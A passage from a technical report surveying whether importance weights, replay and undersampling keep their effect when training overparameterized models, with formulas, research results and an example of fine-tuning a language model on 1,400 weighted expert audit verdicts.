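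Smaller steps make the conflict disappear. At c = 0.01, the average effects under invariant updates are nearly equal, at 0.91% and 0.99%, and the scaled gradient no longer overshoots. Spreading replay through training also avoids the conflict, as long as ordinary steps are stable. Each step is small, the model trains on other examples before a verdict comes up again, and the expected direction is correct at every step. This takes more steps, however. The invariant update is attractive mainly when a learner must use each example once and can't slow down for the few with large weights.

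A single pass also doesn't show what happens in longer training. In a linear model, invariant updates move the parameters only along the features of the training examples, just as scaled gradients do. Zhai and colleagues' result for squared loss therefore suggests that both methods reach the same solution if training continues until the training error is zero. Invariant updates reach it more reliably, but they don't give the example weights a lasting effect.

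### Networks with many layers

The formulas for invariant updates don't apply to deep networks. One step on an example changes the slopes of the network's output with respect to its parameters, so the next gradient points in a different direction, and no single number can summarize twenty steps. Training can still use all twenty steps, but this requires twenty times the compute. Taking them in a row on one audit could also make the network memorize that verdict and get worse at others, which is a reason to spread them out.

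*Robust Implicit Backpropagation* (Fagan and Iyengar, 2018) approximates implicit updates for neural networks. The method updates each layer separately while holding the other layers fixed, and treats everything above that layer as linear. This reduces the problem to a one-variable calculation for each unit, which takes only slightly longer than an ordinary step. The largest stable step size was 20% to 200% higher than with ordinary gradients. The method helped most in recurrent networks, which process sequences and are prone to sudden, very large gradients, and made little difference on small classification tasks. It is impractical for convolutional layers, where the update requires solving a much harder optimization problem.

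Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, developed a simpler method related to these for agents that learn from each experience once, without storing it. They choose how much the network's output should change, for instance by a fixed fraction of the current error, and then calculate the step size that would produce approximately this change. Agents trained this way often performed about as well as agents that store and replay their experience.

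Sharifnassab and colleagues warn that choosing the step size separately for each example changes how much different examples count. They consider this mostly harmless when a model predicts values, but potentially important when it chooses actions. In an audit, for example, if every verdict removed the same fraction of its error, the importance weights would have no effect on the size of the step. One remedy would be to make the fraction depend on the weight. Setting it to 1 − exp(−h · c) reproduces the invariant update exactly for a linear model with squared loss. But both of these papers on neural networks are about step sizes, so they provide little evidence on how well this remedy would handle importance weights.

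Fine-tuning on the 1,400 audits would rarely involve steps on a single example. In a batch of 32, each example contributes one thirty-second of the gradient, so even a weight of 20 at c = 0.2 would remove only 12.5% of that example's error. Overshooting would return if many audits in the batch were nearly identical, because their gradients would add up.

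## The case for weighting: changing the loss, the penalty or the stopping time

Replay and gradual updates both keep the usual loss function. The proofs that importance weights lose their effect also assume that loss, along with little or no penalty on large parameters and training that never stops. Several research groups argue that weights can work in overparameterized networks if one of these conditions changes.

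### A loss that falls more slowly

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, blame the exponential tail of the logistic loss, whose general form for any number of classes is called cross-entropy. With that tail, a weight w adds only ln w to an example's margin, and this head start becomes negligible as margins grow. They propose a loss that falls like a power of the margin m. For margins above 1 the loss is m^(−k), where the user picks the positive number k. For smaller margins it is a scaled logistic loss. Multiplying the tail by a weight gives

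w · m^(−k) = (m / w^(1/k))^(−k).

A weighted example therefore has the same loss as an unweighted one whose margin is smaller by a factor of w^(1/k). For a weight of 10, that factor is 10 if k is 1 and 3.2 if k is 2. Because the weight rescales the margin instead of shifting it, its effect doesn't shrink relative to the margins as training continues.

Training doesn't make the losses equal, though, so the actual ratio between the margins is smaller. In the earlier example, the two points are at −1 and +1, the harmful output has a weight of 10, and each margin grows independently of the other. The slope of the loss is proportional to m^(−k−1), so m^(k+2) grows in proportion to the weight w times the training time. The ratio between the margins settles at 10^(1/(k+2)), which is 2.15 for k = 1 and 1.78 for k = 2, and the boundary settles at −0.37 or −0.28 respectively. Under exponential loss,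 the boundary is at −0.38 when the model's slope is 3 but then drifts back to the midpoint.

Wang and colleagues prove a general version for linear classifiers on separable data. With small enough steps, the parameters end up pointing in the direction that minimizes

Σ wᵢ / mᵢ^k

among all parameter lists of length 1 that classify every example correctly. The weights appear in this expression, whereas the max-margin solution depends only on the examples.

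### Why cubed weights can do better

Wang and colleagues also study accuracy on new data, in a model with two classes and many more dimensions than examples. The training set has τ times as many examples of the common class as of the rare one, and the test set has equal numbers of each, so the unbiased importance weight for a rare example is τ. For k = 1, however, their guarantee of low test error requires a weight between τ³/2 and 2τ³.

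The cube comes from the same calculation as in the two-point example. In so many dimensions, the examples barely affect one another's margins, so a rare example's margin and its contribution to the classifier are both about w^(1/3) times those of a common example. Common examples outnumber rare ones by a factor of τ, so the two classes contribute equally when w^(1/3) = τ, or w = τ³. If the imbalance is 10:1 and the weight is only 10, the rare class contributes about 22% as much as the common one.

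With cubed weights, the test error goes to zero as the dataset and the number of dimensions grow, if the class centres are far enough apart. Under severe imbalance, the max-margin classifier misclassifies at least one in eight test examples. In simulations, cubed weights gave the lowest error at every level of imbalance tested, although the standard weight also did well when the imbalance was mild.

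### Two points or nine

To test the loss on real images, Wang and colleagues trained Byrd and Lipton's cat-and-dog network on ten times as many cats as dogs. They trained it without regularization for 400 epochs, well past the point where it reached perfect training accuracy, and repeated each run with ten seeds. The table gives accuracy on a balanced test set.

| | Cross-entropy | Polynomial tail (k = 1) |
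|---|---|---|
| No weights | 60.5% | 56.4% |
| Standard weights | 57.8% | 60.4% |
| Standard weights to the power 3/2 | 57.4% | 63.0% |

Weights helped with the new loss but not with cross-entropy, which supports the central claim. With standard weights, the new loss beat weighted cross-entropy by 2.6 points. On photographs of faces, the gain was 1.4 points. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) reported gains of 2–3% in a workshop version of the paper.

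The gain of about 9 points in the 2022 abstract needed more tuning. A search over 25 combinations of settings picked k = 2 and cubed weights, which reached 67.3%. The gain is also measured against a weak baseline, weighted cross-entropy, which did worse than cross-entropy without weights. Wang and colleagues attribute that difference to large variation between runs. Compared with the unweighted network, the tuned loss gains about 7 points and the new loss with standard weights gains nothing.

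The best exponent was also the largest one in the search. The two-point calculation suggests a fourth power for k = 2, so even larger weights might have helped if training had remained stable. In the untuned experiments, Wang and colleagues had to limit the exponents to 3/2 and 2 to keep training stable.

On the face photographs, worst-group accuracy was 43% with weighted cross-entropy, 53% with the tuned loss and 72% with undersampling. The undersampling result had a standard error of almost 9 points because the smallest group had only 33 photographs.

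### Asking for a larger margin

Another approach is to change the margin that each example needs. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, combine three adjustments in what they call the vector-scaling loss. For two classes, it is

ω · ln(1 + exp(ι − Δ · m)),

where ω is the importance weight, ι is an additive adjustment and Δ is a multiplicative one. Each class has its own values. For large margins, the loss is almost exactly exp(ln ω + ι − Δ · m). The first two adjustments therefore add constants that become negligible as m grows, while Δ continues to matter. An example with Δ = 1/2 needs twice the margin to reach the same loss.

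Kini and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers on separable data. They minimize the loss under a bound on the size of the parameters. As that bound grows indefinitely, the solution approaches a max-margin classifier whose required margins for the two classes are inversely proportional to their Δ values. The importance weights and the additive terms don't affect which classifier the solution approaches. In the two-point example, setting Δ to 1/2 for the harmful output and 1 for the acceptable one puts the boundary at −1/3.

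Early in training, however, Δ has the opposite effect. When the margin is zero, the slope of the loss is proportional to ω · Δ, so a Δ of 1/2 has the same effect as halving the importance weight. A rare class that should end up with a larger margin therefore falls behind at first. Kini and colleagues offset this with the additive term, and an importance weight of 2 would also cancel it at the start. Importance weights matter most at the start of training and margin adjustments at the end, so the two complement each other.

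Audits need to correct for imbalance between routine and high-risk outputs, and either kind can be acceptable or harmful. Kini and colleagues give a version of their loss with separate settings for groups within a class, but they warn that these are harder to interpret as ratios between margins.

A method's settings can matter more than the choice of method. When Wang and colleagues tested the vector-scaling loss on images of cats and dogs, it reached 58.6% with the best settings near the published range. A wider search raised this to 69.3%, the best result of any method they tried on those images.

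### A formula for the margins

Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, calculate how large the margins should be in a simplified case. The examples of each class scatter randomly around a centre in a space with very many dimensions, and a signal strength s measures how clearly the centre stands out. Suppose there are two classes with the same s, and a linear classifier without an intercept trains on cross-entropy until it reaches the max-margin solution. Its error rate on the rare class is approximately

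Q(s · N(rare) / √(N(rare) + N(common))),

where N is the number of training examples in a class and Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z.

With s = 1 and 10 rare examples, the error rate on the rare class is 1.3% when there are 10 common examples, 17% when there are 100, and 38% when there are 1,000. Adding common examples makes the model worse at recognizing the rare class because the classifier is roughly the sum of one class's examples minus the sum of the other's, and the random noise in the common examples outweighs the few rare ones. If the model also learns an intercept, the error on the rare class approaches 100% as the number of dimensions grows.

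The best margins in this case are inversely proportional to class size. With 10 rare and 100 common examples, they reduce the error from 17% to 0.13%. Undersampling, which discards 90 of the common examples, also removes most of the error but leaves 1.3%, because it doesn't use all the data.

Wang and colleagues' cubed weights also give rare examples about τ times the margin of common ones. In both models, the standard importance weight should set the ratio of margins instead of multiplying the loss. Both models assume class imbalance and a balanced test set, so the result may not carry over to audits.

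Mor and Carmon also analyse post-hoc logit adjustment, a correction that takes less compute. It trains the classifier without weights and then adds a constant to each class's score. In their model, this does at least as well as adjusting the margins if all classes have equal signal strength, but neither method is best in every case.

Their predictions held up fairly well for simple classifiers on real images but less well for a fine-tuned neural network. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, on three imbalanced sets of photographs. Their formula for the post-hoc adjustment did slightly better than the usual formula on one set and worse on the other two.

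### Stopping while the weights still matter

Early stopping leaves the loss alone and relies on the period when weights do have an effect. Zhao and Thrampoulidis explain this period with a formula. In their simplified network with squared loss, the time needed to learn a distinction between classes is

T = 1/(σ · λ).

Here σ measures how strongly the distinction shows up in the training labels, and λ is the factor by which the weights speed up learning it. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, σ is √R for distinguishing two common classes and 1 for distinguishing two rare ones. Without weights, λ is 1 for every distinction.

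The table compares the formula at R = 10 with their experiment on handwritten digits, which had the same imbalance.

| Distinction | Digits, no weights | Formula, no weights | Formula, with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common from common | Step 40 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Common from rare | Step 150 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Rare from rare | Step 183 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The formula predicts the order correctly but not the timing of the middle row. It predicts that learning to separate common from rare digits takes 1.35 times as long as learning the first distinction, but the real network took almost four times as long. With weights, the network's test accuracy on the rare digits also rose much earlier.

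Weights help more as the imbalance grows. The last distinction takes √R times as long to learn as the first without weights, or ten times as long at R = 100, but at most about 1.41 times as long with them. Since training ends at the same solution either way, weights help only if training stops before reaching it.

The weights in the formula are inversely proportional to the square root of class size, rather than to class size itself as is standard, so at R = 10 a rare example gets 3.2 times the weight of a common one. According to the formula, the standard 10:1 weights would overcorrect, and the model would learn to separate the rare classes about three times as fast as the common ones. But the digit experiment used the standard weights and produced balanced progress, so the square root is not a reliable rule for real networks.

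Early stopping worked about as well as a new loss in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. On the faces, it raised the accuracy of weighted cross-entropy from 79.3% to 84.9%, which is higher than the polynomial-tailed loss reached without early stopping. On cats and dogs, it raised accuracy from 57.8% to 62.5%, which matches the untuned polynomial-tailed loss but not the tuned one. Zhai and colleagues, however, cite benchmark studies of real applications in which such methods did not significantly improve on unweighted training, even with early stopping.

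### A penalty that worsens the fit

An L2 penalty restored part of the effect of weights for Byrd and Lipton. Zhai and colleagues show why a mild penalty isn't enough. They add to the weighted loss a term

(μ/2) · (squared distance of the parameters from their starting point),

where μ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the earlier example with three parameters and two audited outputs, the weights noticeably change the prediction only when the penalty is large. The targets are 1 and 0, and without a penalty the model predicts 1/3 for a new output with features (0, 0, 1), whatever the weights. With a penalty of μ = 0.01, weights of 10 and 1 give a prediction of 0.334, and swapping them gives 0.331. With μ = 1, the two predictions are 0.38 and 0.21.

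But with μ = 1, the penalty prevents the model from fitting its training data, and the weights influence where the errors fall. The model predicts 0.94 and 0.19 for the two targets when the first output has the larger weight, and 0.60 and 0.02 when the second does.

Zhai and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable for very wide networks with squared loss. If the training loss of a penalized, weighted network still falls below ε, its predictions differ from those of an unweighted, unpenalized network by at most a constant times √ε, plus a term that goes to zero as width grows. They prove a similar but weaker result for logistic loss. In their test on six images of digits, weighted and unweighted training led to the same parameters when the penalty strength μ was 0.1. With μ = 10, the parameters differed, but the training loss no longer went to zero.

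A worse fit isn't always harmful, since a model that matches every verdict has also learned the experts' mistakes. But the penalty can weaken the fit to correct verdicts as well as mistaken ones.

### Training fewer parameters

Weights also keep their effect if the trained part of the model is too small to fit everything, as in the last-layer retraining that *Thumb on the Scale* studies. Let δ be the number of inputs to the last layer divided by the number of retraining examples, π the rare class's share of the examples, and r the ratio of common to rare examples. For squared loss and normally distributed data, the weight that minimizes the error on the worse-off class is

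r + (r − 1) · δ/(2π − δ).

The standard weight is r, and the second term corrects for limited data. If 20% of the examples are rare and δ is 0.2, the best weight is 4 + 3 · (0.2/0.2) = 7. If δ is greater than 2π, no finite weight can make the two error rates equal.

The paper's equations also give the error rates for this example, with a signal strength of 2:

| | Error on rare class | Error on common class |
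|---|---|---|
| No weights | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Standard weight of 4 | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| Best weight of 7 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Undersampling to equal numbers | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Most of the benefit comes from using weights at all. Raising the weight from 4 to 7 barely helps the rare class and hurts the common class more. Undersampling does badly because it leaves too few examples for the number of parameters.

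The correction mattered more in tests on real images with very little data. With 20 retraining examples, the larger weight gave a much lower error on the worse-off class than the standard weight did. The formula requires an estimate of how many of the layer's inputs carry useful information. For this, the researchers counted the directions that account for 99% of the variation, and found three for photographs of faces and two for planes and trucks.

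This estimate would be crucial for audits. A language model's last layer with 4,096 inputs has more parameters than there are audits, so it could probably still fit all 1,400 verdicts. Weighting would then have a lasting effect only if most of those inputs were nearly irrelevant and training didn't use them to memorize verdicts.

Last-layer weights can also make results worse. Hill and colleagues found that weighting by group did so on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with balanced classes but unbalanced groups. They attribute this to putting too much weight on noisy examples from small groups.

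In *Enhanced Imitation Learning of Model Predictive Control through Importance Weighting*, Izquierdo Gómez, López Gajardo and colleagues (2026; first published in an engineering journal in 2024) trained a network with ten hidden units to imitate a slower algorithm that controls a power converter. They gave larger weights to examples similar to the converter's normal operation. The network had about 80 parameters and a million training examples, so it could not memorize them.

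After 100 epochs, the weighted network's error in normal operation was a third lower than an unweighted network's, but its average error over all possible conditions was 10% higher. In tests on a real converter with a load attached, the weighted network controlled the voltage almost as accurately as the original algorithm. Its error was relatively large without a load, a condition that had been given little weight. As the classical theory predicts, weighting moved errors from important cases to unimportant ones, but this result is weak evidence about overparameterized networks.

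### Choosing settings for an audit

A weight of 1/p needs no tuning because it follows from the audit rate. Each of these remedies adds at least one quantity to set or estimate. The polynomial tail needs a value for k and usually an exponent for the weights. Margin adjustment needs a Δ for each group, early stopping needs a stopping time, a penalty needs a strength, and last-layer retraining needs an estimate of how many inputs matter.

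The training weights may also have to differ from 1/p. In the audit example, a routine audit has ten times the weight of a high-risk one. Cubing the weights would turn 10:1 into 1,000:1, giving the 400 routine audits 99.75% of the total weight. The 1,000 high-risk verdicts would then have almost no influence on training until the model had fitted the routine audits well. Taking square roots, as in the early-stopping formula, would turn 10:1 into 3.2:1. The two adjustments go in opposite directions because cubing gives each class equal influence on the final classifier, while taking square roots makes the model learn each distinction equally fast.

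The audit rate is still useful for choosing between settings. Wang and colleagues chose when to stop training by measuring accuracy on held-out data, and they weighted that accuracy by the unbiased importance weights even when they trained with larger ones. An auditor could do the same by setting aside a fifth of the verdicts (80 routine and 200 high-risk). If the model is right about 90% of them, the weighted accuracy has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, mostly because there are so few routine verdicts. Comparing two models on the same verdicts removes some of this noise, but many of the gains in these experiments are no larger than that standard error. The best result among 25 combinations of settings could therefore easily be due to luck.

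With so few verdicts, it makes sense to start with the remedy that has the fewest settings, which is to use standard weights, train for a few epochs, and test the model on held-out verdicts after each epoch. A new loss or adjusted margins become more attractive if the model must train for much longer, or if there are enough held-out routine verdicts to tune the extra settings.

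## Whether repeated examples keep their effect when training runs long

Repeating examples requires no new loss function, penalty or stopping rule, so it would be an attractive substitute for importance weights if its effect lasted longer. Byrd and Lipton changed the mix of images in the training set by removing some, and the network's predictions shifted and stayed shifted. This doesn't show that repeating images has a lasting effect, because removing an image affects the trained network differently from repeating one.

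### Removing images

Byrd and Lipton removed some of either the cat images or the dog images and trained their usual network on the rest. The network then gave more images the label of whichever animal had more training images. This happened with test images of cats and dogs, images from the other eight classes, and random noise.

They also tried to undo the shift with importance weights. For example, if they had kept a quarter of the dogs, they would multiply the loss on every cat by a quarter so that both classes had equal total weight. The predictions were still lopsided.

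Byrd and Lipton suggest that undersampling might be an alternative to weighting when the training set is large enough. They did not train any network on repeated examples, but they note that, according to max-margin theory, repeating examples would work no better than weighting them.

The failed correction is also indirect evidence against repeating examples. Repeating the remaining dog examples would produce the same average gradient as weighting them did, so repetition could work where weighting failed only because of variation between training steps.

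### What the proofs imply for copies

In the earlier example with two points on a line, ten copies of the harmful output give exactly the same loss as one copy with a weight of 10. When each step uses the whole training set, the boundary therefore drifts back to the midpoint as before, and the repeated examples lose their effect. Replay normally uses random batches, however, so an example's influence varies from step to step.

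For linear models with squared loss, Theorem 1 by Zhai and colleagues covers random draws, because they amount to weights that change at every step. So if replay brings the training error to zero, it reaches the same solution as ordinary training from the same starting point.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the error reaches zero. Theorem 2 does, but only if each weight settles at a fixed positive value, and under random draws the weights never settle. A short calculation fills this gap when each step uses one example. Let θ\* be the solution that fits every target and that training can reach. Let e be the current error on the drawn example, x its features, η the step size and c = η‖x‖². The step changes the squared distance between the parameters and θ\* by

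−η · (2 − c) · e².

If c is below 2 for every example, the distance never grows, and it shrinks whenever the drawn example still has an error. Because replay keeps drawing every example, the errors go to zero and the parameters converge to θ\*. The replay rates affect only how quickly the parameters get there and what path they take.

Repeating examples can still change the path of training a lot. In the earlier model with three parameters and two audited outputs, training always ends with a prediction of 1/3 for a new output with features (0, 0, 1). Suppose training takes small steps. If it draws the first audit ten times as often as the second, the prediction rises to about 0.45 before falling back to 1/3. If it draws the second audit ten times as often as the first, the prediction rises to 1/3 without going above it. Replay would therefore have a clear effect on the prediction if training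 stopped halfway.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Srebro and Soudry, 2018) extends the max-margin theorem from full-batch training to SGD with a fixed step size. The result covers linear classifiers without an intercept, trained on separable data with logistic or similar loss. If the step size is small enough, the direction of the parameters approaches the max-margin direction at the same 1/ln t rate as in full-batch training. This holds both for random batches and for complete passes through the data in any order.

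Nacson and colleagues assume that training draws every example equally often, so they don't treat replay directly. But drawing evenly from a dataset that contains ten copies of each routine audit amounts to replay. The copies don't change the max-margin problem, because each one only repeats the requirement that the example have a margin of at least 1. The theorem holds for "almost all" datasets, which could exclude some with exact duplicates, so applying it to replay is an inference. If that inference is right, the effect of replay fades as slowly as that of weights.

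The stability argument by An and colleagues is the best reason to doubt that replay and weights always lead to the same solution. With larger steps than these proofs allow, heavy weights can make training leave a solution where replay would have stayed. In a linear model with squared loss, the weighted run would then fail to converge, since it has no other solution to reach. A deep network has many solutions, so the two methods could end at different ones. However, the argument does not imply that the solution replay tends to reach gives routine outputs the emphasis specified by a weight of 1/p.

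### Translating into Romanian

Li and colleagues compared replay and weights directly in their translation experiments. Each model learned to translate English into Romanian, with 600,000 sentence pairs, alongside French, with 40 million, or Czech, with 56 million. A setting called the temperature, τ, controlled the amount of replay. A language with N sentence pairs gets a share of the draws proportional to N^(1/τ), so a temperature of 1 keeps the original frequencies and higher temperatures bring the shares closer together. For Czech and Romanian, the formula gives these values:

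| Temperature | Romanian share of draws | Equivalent importance weight on Romanian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1 |
| 2 | 9.4% | 8.8 |
| 3 | 18% | 17 |
| 5 | 29% | 27 |

Li and colleagues trained two models at each of three temperatures (2, 3 and 5), one with replay and the other with the original frequencies and equivalent weights. Replay converged faster every time, by a wider margin at higher temperatures, which they attribute to its steadier training steps. The weighted models eventually caught up, so replay sped up training but had no lasting advantage over weighting.

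In the French and Romanian experiment, the model trained with replay overfitted Romanian at temperatures of 3 and 5 while it was still improving at French. Li and colleagues conclude that replay is more prone to overfitting, but it may only overfit sooner because it makes faster progress on Romanian. Comparing the two methods at equal training loss on Romanian would help show which explanation is right.

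They propose a schedule called Cooldown to keep the speed without the overfitting. It uses a temperature of 5 for the first half of training and 1 for the second. They tested it on translation from English into several languages and on a language model trained on English, Italian, Chinese and Swahili text. The table gives BLEU scores for translation, which measure overlap with human translations (higher is better), and validation losses for the language model (lower is better).

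| | BLEU, languages with most data | BLEU, languages with least data | Loss, English | Loss, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 throughout | 28.3 | 30.4 | 2.67 | 4.09 |
| Temperature 5 throughout | 26.6 | 32.4 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| Cooldown | 28.1 | 32.4 | 2.75 | 2.94 |

During the second half of training, which lasted 30,000 steps for translation and 50,000 for the language model, the smaller languages appeared only at their original low frequencies, yet the models kept the benefit of the earlier replay. In a separate test with Chinese and Romanian, replaying Romanian early also worked better than replaying it late. If replay lost its effect soon after it stopped, the late schedule should have worked better.

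Early replay can therefore have a lasting effect on a model that is still far from fitting all its text. But Li and colleagues didn't test a schedule that starts with large weights and then lowers them, so large early weights may have a lasting effect too.

### Why removing examples works

Overparameterized classifiers are a harder test, and undersampling works much better than weighting on them. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different widths to recognize blond hair in the celebrity photographs mentioned earlier. A network can do well on average by using gender as a shortcut and still fail on the few blond men. The importance weights gave each of the four combinations of hair colour and gender the same total influence.

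The narrowest network couldn't fit all its training photographs, and its error on the worst group was 25.6%. In networks wide enough to fit every photograph, that error rose above 60%. Sagawa and colleagues then cut every group to the size of the smallest one, which left 3.4% of the photographs. A wide network trained on these had a worst-group error of 15.1%, but its average error was 11.1%, compared with 4.6% for the best wide network trained on all the photographs without weights.

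They found a similar pattern for weights on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto backgrounds. Most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water, so a model can often guess the type of bird from the background. With weights, a small model reached a worst-group error of 26.6%, while models that fitted all the data had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%.

Sagawa and colleagues explain this by how many examples a model must memorize. Suppose 2,700 training examples follow a shortcut and 300 break it, so a model that uses the shortcut has to memorize those 300. Suppose also that the genuine cue is noisy, so a model that relies on it has to memorize 20% of all the examples, or 600. Training tends to favour the solution that needs less memorization, which here is the shortcut.

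Removing 2,400 of the examples that follow the shortcut leaves 300 of each kind. The shortcut still requires memorizing 300 exceptions, but the genuine cue requires memorizing only 120 examples, so training favours the genuine cue.

Replay shows each exception nine times so that the two kinds of examples appear equally often, but a network that memorizes an exception once fits all nine copies. The comparison is therefore still between memorizing 300 distinct examples and memorizing 600.

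Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers, where memorizing an example means using its random noise to fit its label. If the classifier uses the shortcut, the squared norm of its parameters is at most a constant plus a multiple of the number of exceptions, while if it uses the genuine cue, the squared norm is at least a multiple of the total number of examples. The max-margin solution has the smaller norm, so it uses the shortcut when exceptions are rare enough.

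*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives another reason, which applies when extreme values are fairly common in the data. A large group is likely to contain more extreme examples than a small one, and extreme examples can determine where the max-margin boundary falls. The paper proves that cutting all groups to the same size lowers the worst-group error in this case. Copying the small group's examples would not change its extreme values.

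### Replay and weights decline together

Replay looks much better when researchers can choose the best moment to stop. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared replay with undersampling on four standard datasets, trying 50 combinations of settings for each method and running each combination five times. The paper calls replay "reweighting" because replay changes the examples' sampling weights, but it didn't test weights on the loss.

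| Worst-group accuracy | No balancing | Replay by group | Undersampling by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity photographs | 79.7% | 84.3% | 85.6% |
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 87.6% | 89.1% |
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | 67.6% | 69.6% | 68.9% |
| Toxic comments | 61.3% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Average | 73.5% | 78.4% | 78.8% |

Replay clearly helped, and was almost as good as undersampling, when Idrissi and colleagues picked the settings and the epoch by worst-group accuracy on held-out examples with group labels. When they picked them by average accuracy instead, the mean worst-group accuracy fell to 57.9% without balancing, 61.2% with replay and 68.4% with undersampling. Undersampling depended much less on how they made that choice.

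They also trained a linear classifier on simulated data with a shortcut, a genuine cue and 1,200 noise features. Replay worked at first, but accuracy on the worst group declined as training continued. They recommend trying undersampling first, partly because its results stay stable in long training runs.

LaBonte and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether replay keeps its effect longer than weights do. They replayed the rarer class under the same conditions as the class weights described earlier. On the celebrity photographs and the toxic comments, worst-group accuracy collapsed under replay just as it did under weights. Undersampling by class avoided the collapse on both datasets.

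They blame overfitting for the collapse under both methods. Over 20 epochs, class-balanced resampling shows the network each celebrity photograph of a blond person about 67 times and every other photograph about 12 times. The training set contains only 1,387 photographs of blond men, so the network has many chances to memorize each one.

The shrinking head start probably isn't the main cause here. These runs ended at a training loss of roughly 0.001, which corresponds to a margin of about 7. Replaying the rarer class at the imbalance ratio of 5.71 adds about 1.7, still a quarter of that margin.

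Undersampling can also harm a rare group within a common class. LaBonte and colleagues found this on Waterbirds, where balancing the two classes means removing about 70% of the landbirds. This cuts the rare group, landbirds on water, from 184 pictures to about 56, and worst-group accuracy falls.

Their remedy is to undersample partway and correct the remaining imbalance with replay. On Waterbirds, they removed landbirds until there were two for every waterbird, then drew both classes equally often. Worst-group accuracy was 81.1%, compared with 79.9% for replay alone. The mixed approach also did best on toxic comments, while undersampling alone remained best on the celebrity photographs.

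The audit example allows a similar compromise. Keeping 400 of the 1,000 high-risk verdicts and showing each routine verdict four times as often would restore the four-to-one balance. It would discard 600 verdicts, compared with 900 for full undersampling, and repeat each routine verdict less than half as often as full replay does.

Hill and colleagues reran the comparison, balancing groups instead of classes. Repeating examples and reweighting both collapsed again on the celebrity photographs and the toxic comments. On MultiNLI, only reweighting collapsed, which is the clearest case in these experiments of repeated examples keeping an effect that reweighting loses.

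The noisy examples that Hill and colleagues blame can't fully explain the result, because replay gives them the same average emphasis as reweighting. Balancing the groups makes an example from the smallest group count about 44 times as much as one from the largest. Reweighting applies that emphasis in rare, very large steps, so the instability described by An and colleagues is a plausible cause. However, the result comes from only one dataset. BERT never fitted MultiNLI completely in the experiments by LaBonte and colleagues, so the result may be weak evidence about fully converged training.

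The right amount of replay also varies between datasets. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) tested sampling exponents from 0.9 to 2.1, with higher values drawing small groups more often. Worst-group accuracy was highest with an exponent of about 1.8 on Waterbirds, and about 1.2 on the celebrity photographs and on MetaShift, another image collection. Above those values, training became less stable and the models appeared to overfit the small groups.

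### When the groups follow the same rule

Replaying or reweighting examples can help only if changing their emphasis changes what the model ought to learn. Kumar and Rose (2026) tested this with simulated data in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*. Each training set had 5,000 cases from two groups, and they repeated every simulation 1,000 times with logistic regression, random forests (collections of decision trees) and small neural networks.

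Replay and weights both made the models better at ranking cases in the under-represented group when the link between features and outcomes differed between the groups. Otherwise, both methods only added noise. We can learn little about overparameterized networks from such small models and datasets, but the distinction applies to audits too. If experts judge routine and high-risk outputs by the same standard, and the model can learn that standard from either kind, weights or replay may have little to correct.

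### Fine-tuning for a few epochs

Most of the declines above appeared in runs that continued until the model had nearly fitted its data. Language-model fine-tuning is usually shorter, and replay can clearly affect its results. In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 2.7 billion parameters for three epochs on 262,000 mathematical problems with answers.

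Researchers trained a model with 70 million parameters for a third of an epoch and recorded how quickly its loss fell on each example. The loss stayed high on about 38% of the examples, so they added duplicates of these to the training set. Accuracy on standard mathematics tests improved for every model they fine-tuned, with relative gains of up to 18%.

More training steps don't explain the gain. When Gangavarapu and colleagues duplicated the same number of randomly chosen examples, accuracy was about the same as without duplicates, and duplicating easy examples lowered it. Using both exact copies and rewritten versions of the hard problems worked best. Rewritten versions alone helped less than exact copies alone, perhaps because only about half of them were hard.

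These results show that repeating selected examples can matter in a three-epoch run. They don't show that replay works better than weighting, because Gangavarapu and colleagues report no comparison with a larger loss weight on the hard examples. The researchers also chose examples by difficulty, whereas an audit weight depends on how likely the experts were to check an output. A rarely audited output may be easy, in which case extra copies of it could be as unhelpful as the duplicated easy problems were.

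### How many repeats are too many?

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) gives a widely used estimate of the effect of repeating data in pretraining. With a fixed amount of compute, training for up to four epochs on the same text gave almost the same loss as training on fresh text. Further repeats helped less and less, and eventually not at all. Some more recent developers have used more repeats, including those of Phi-4.

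Those limits apply to repeating a whole dataset, usually of billions of tokens. Replay repeats a small part of the data much more often than the rest, and Li and colleagues saw overfitting on Romanian well before the model had finished learning French. The training set as a whole can therefore stay within those limits even when one group is repeated heavily.

Repeats add up quickly in the audit example. Three ordinary epochs on the 1,400 verdicts take 4,200 draws. The table compares weights with replay for that number of draws, and also shows a replay run long enough to draw each high-risk verdict three times on average.

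| | Weights | Replay, same length | Replay, longer run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total draws | 4,200 | 4,200 | 15,000 |
| Draws per routine verdict | 3 | 8.4 | 30 |
| Draws per high-risk verdict | 3 | 0.84 | 3 |

In the shorter replay run, random drawing would miss about 430 of the 1,000 high-risk verdicts, so the experts' work on those outputs would not influence the model. Going through the high-risk verdicts in shuffled order would miss 160. The longer run would miss about 50 with random drawing, but it takes 3.6 times as much computation and shows each routine verdict 30 times.

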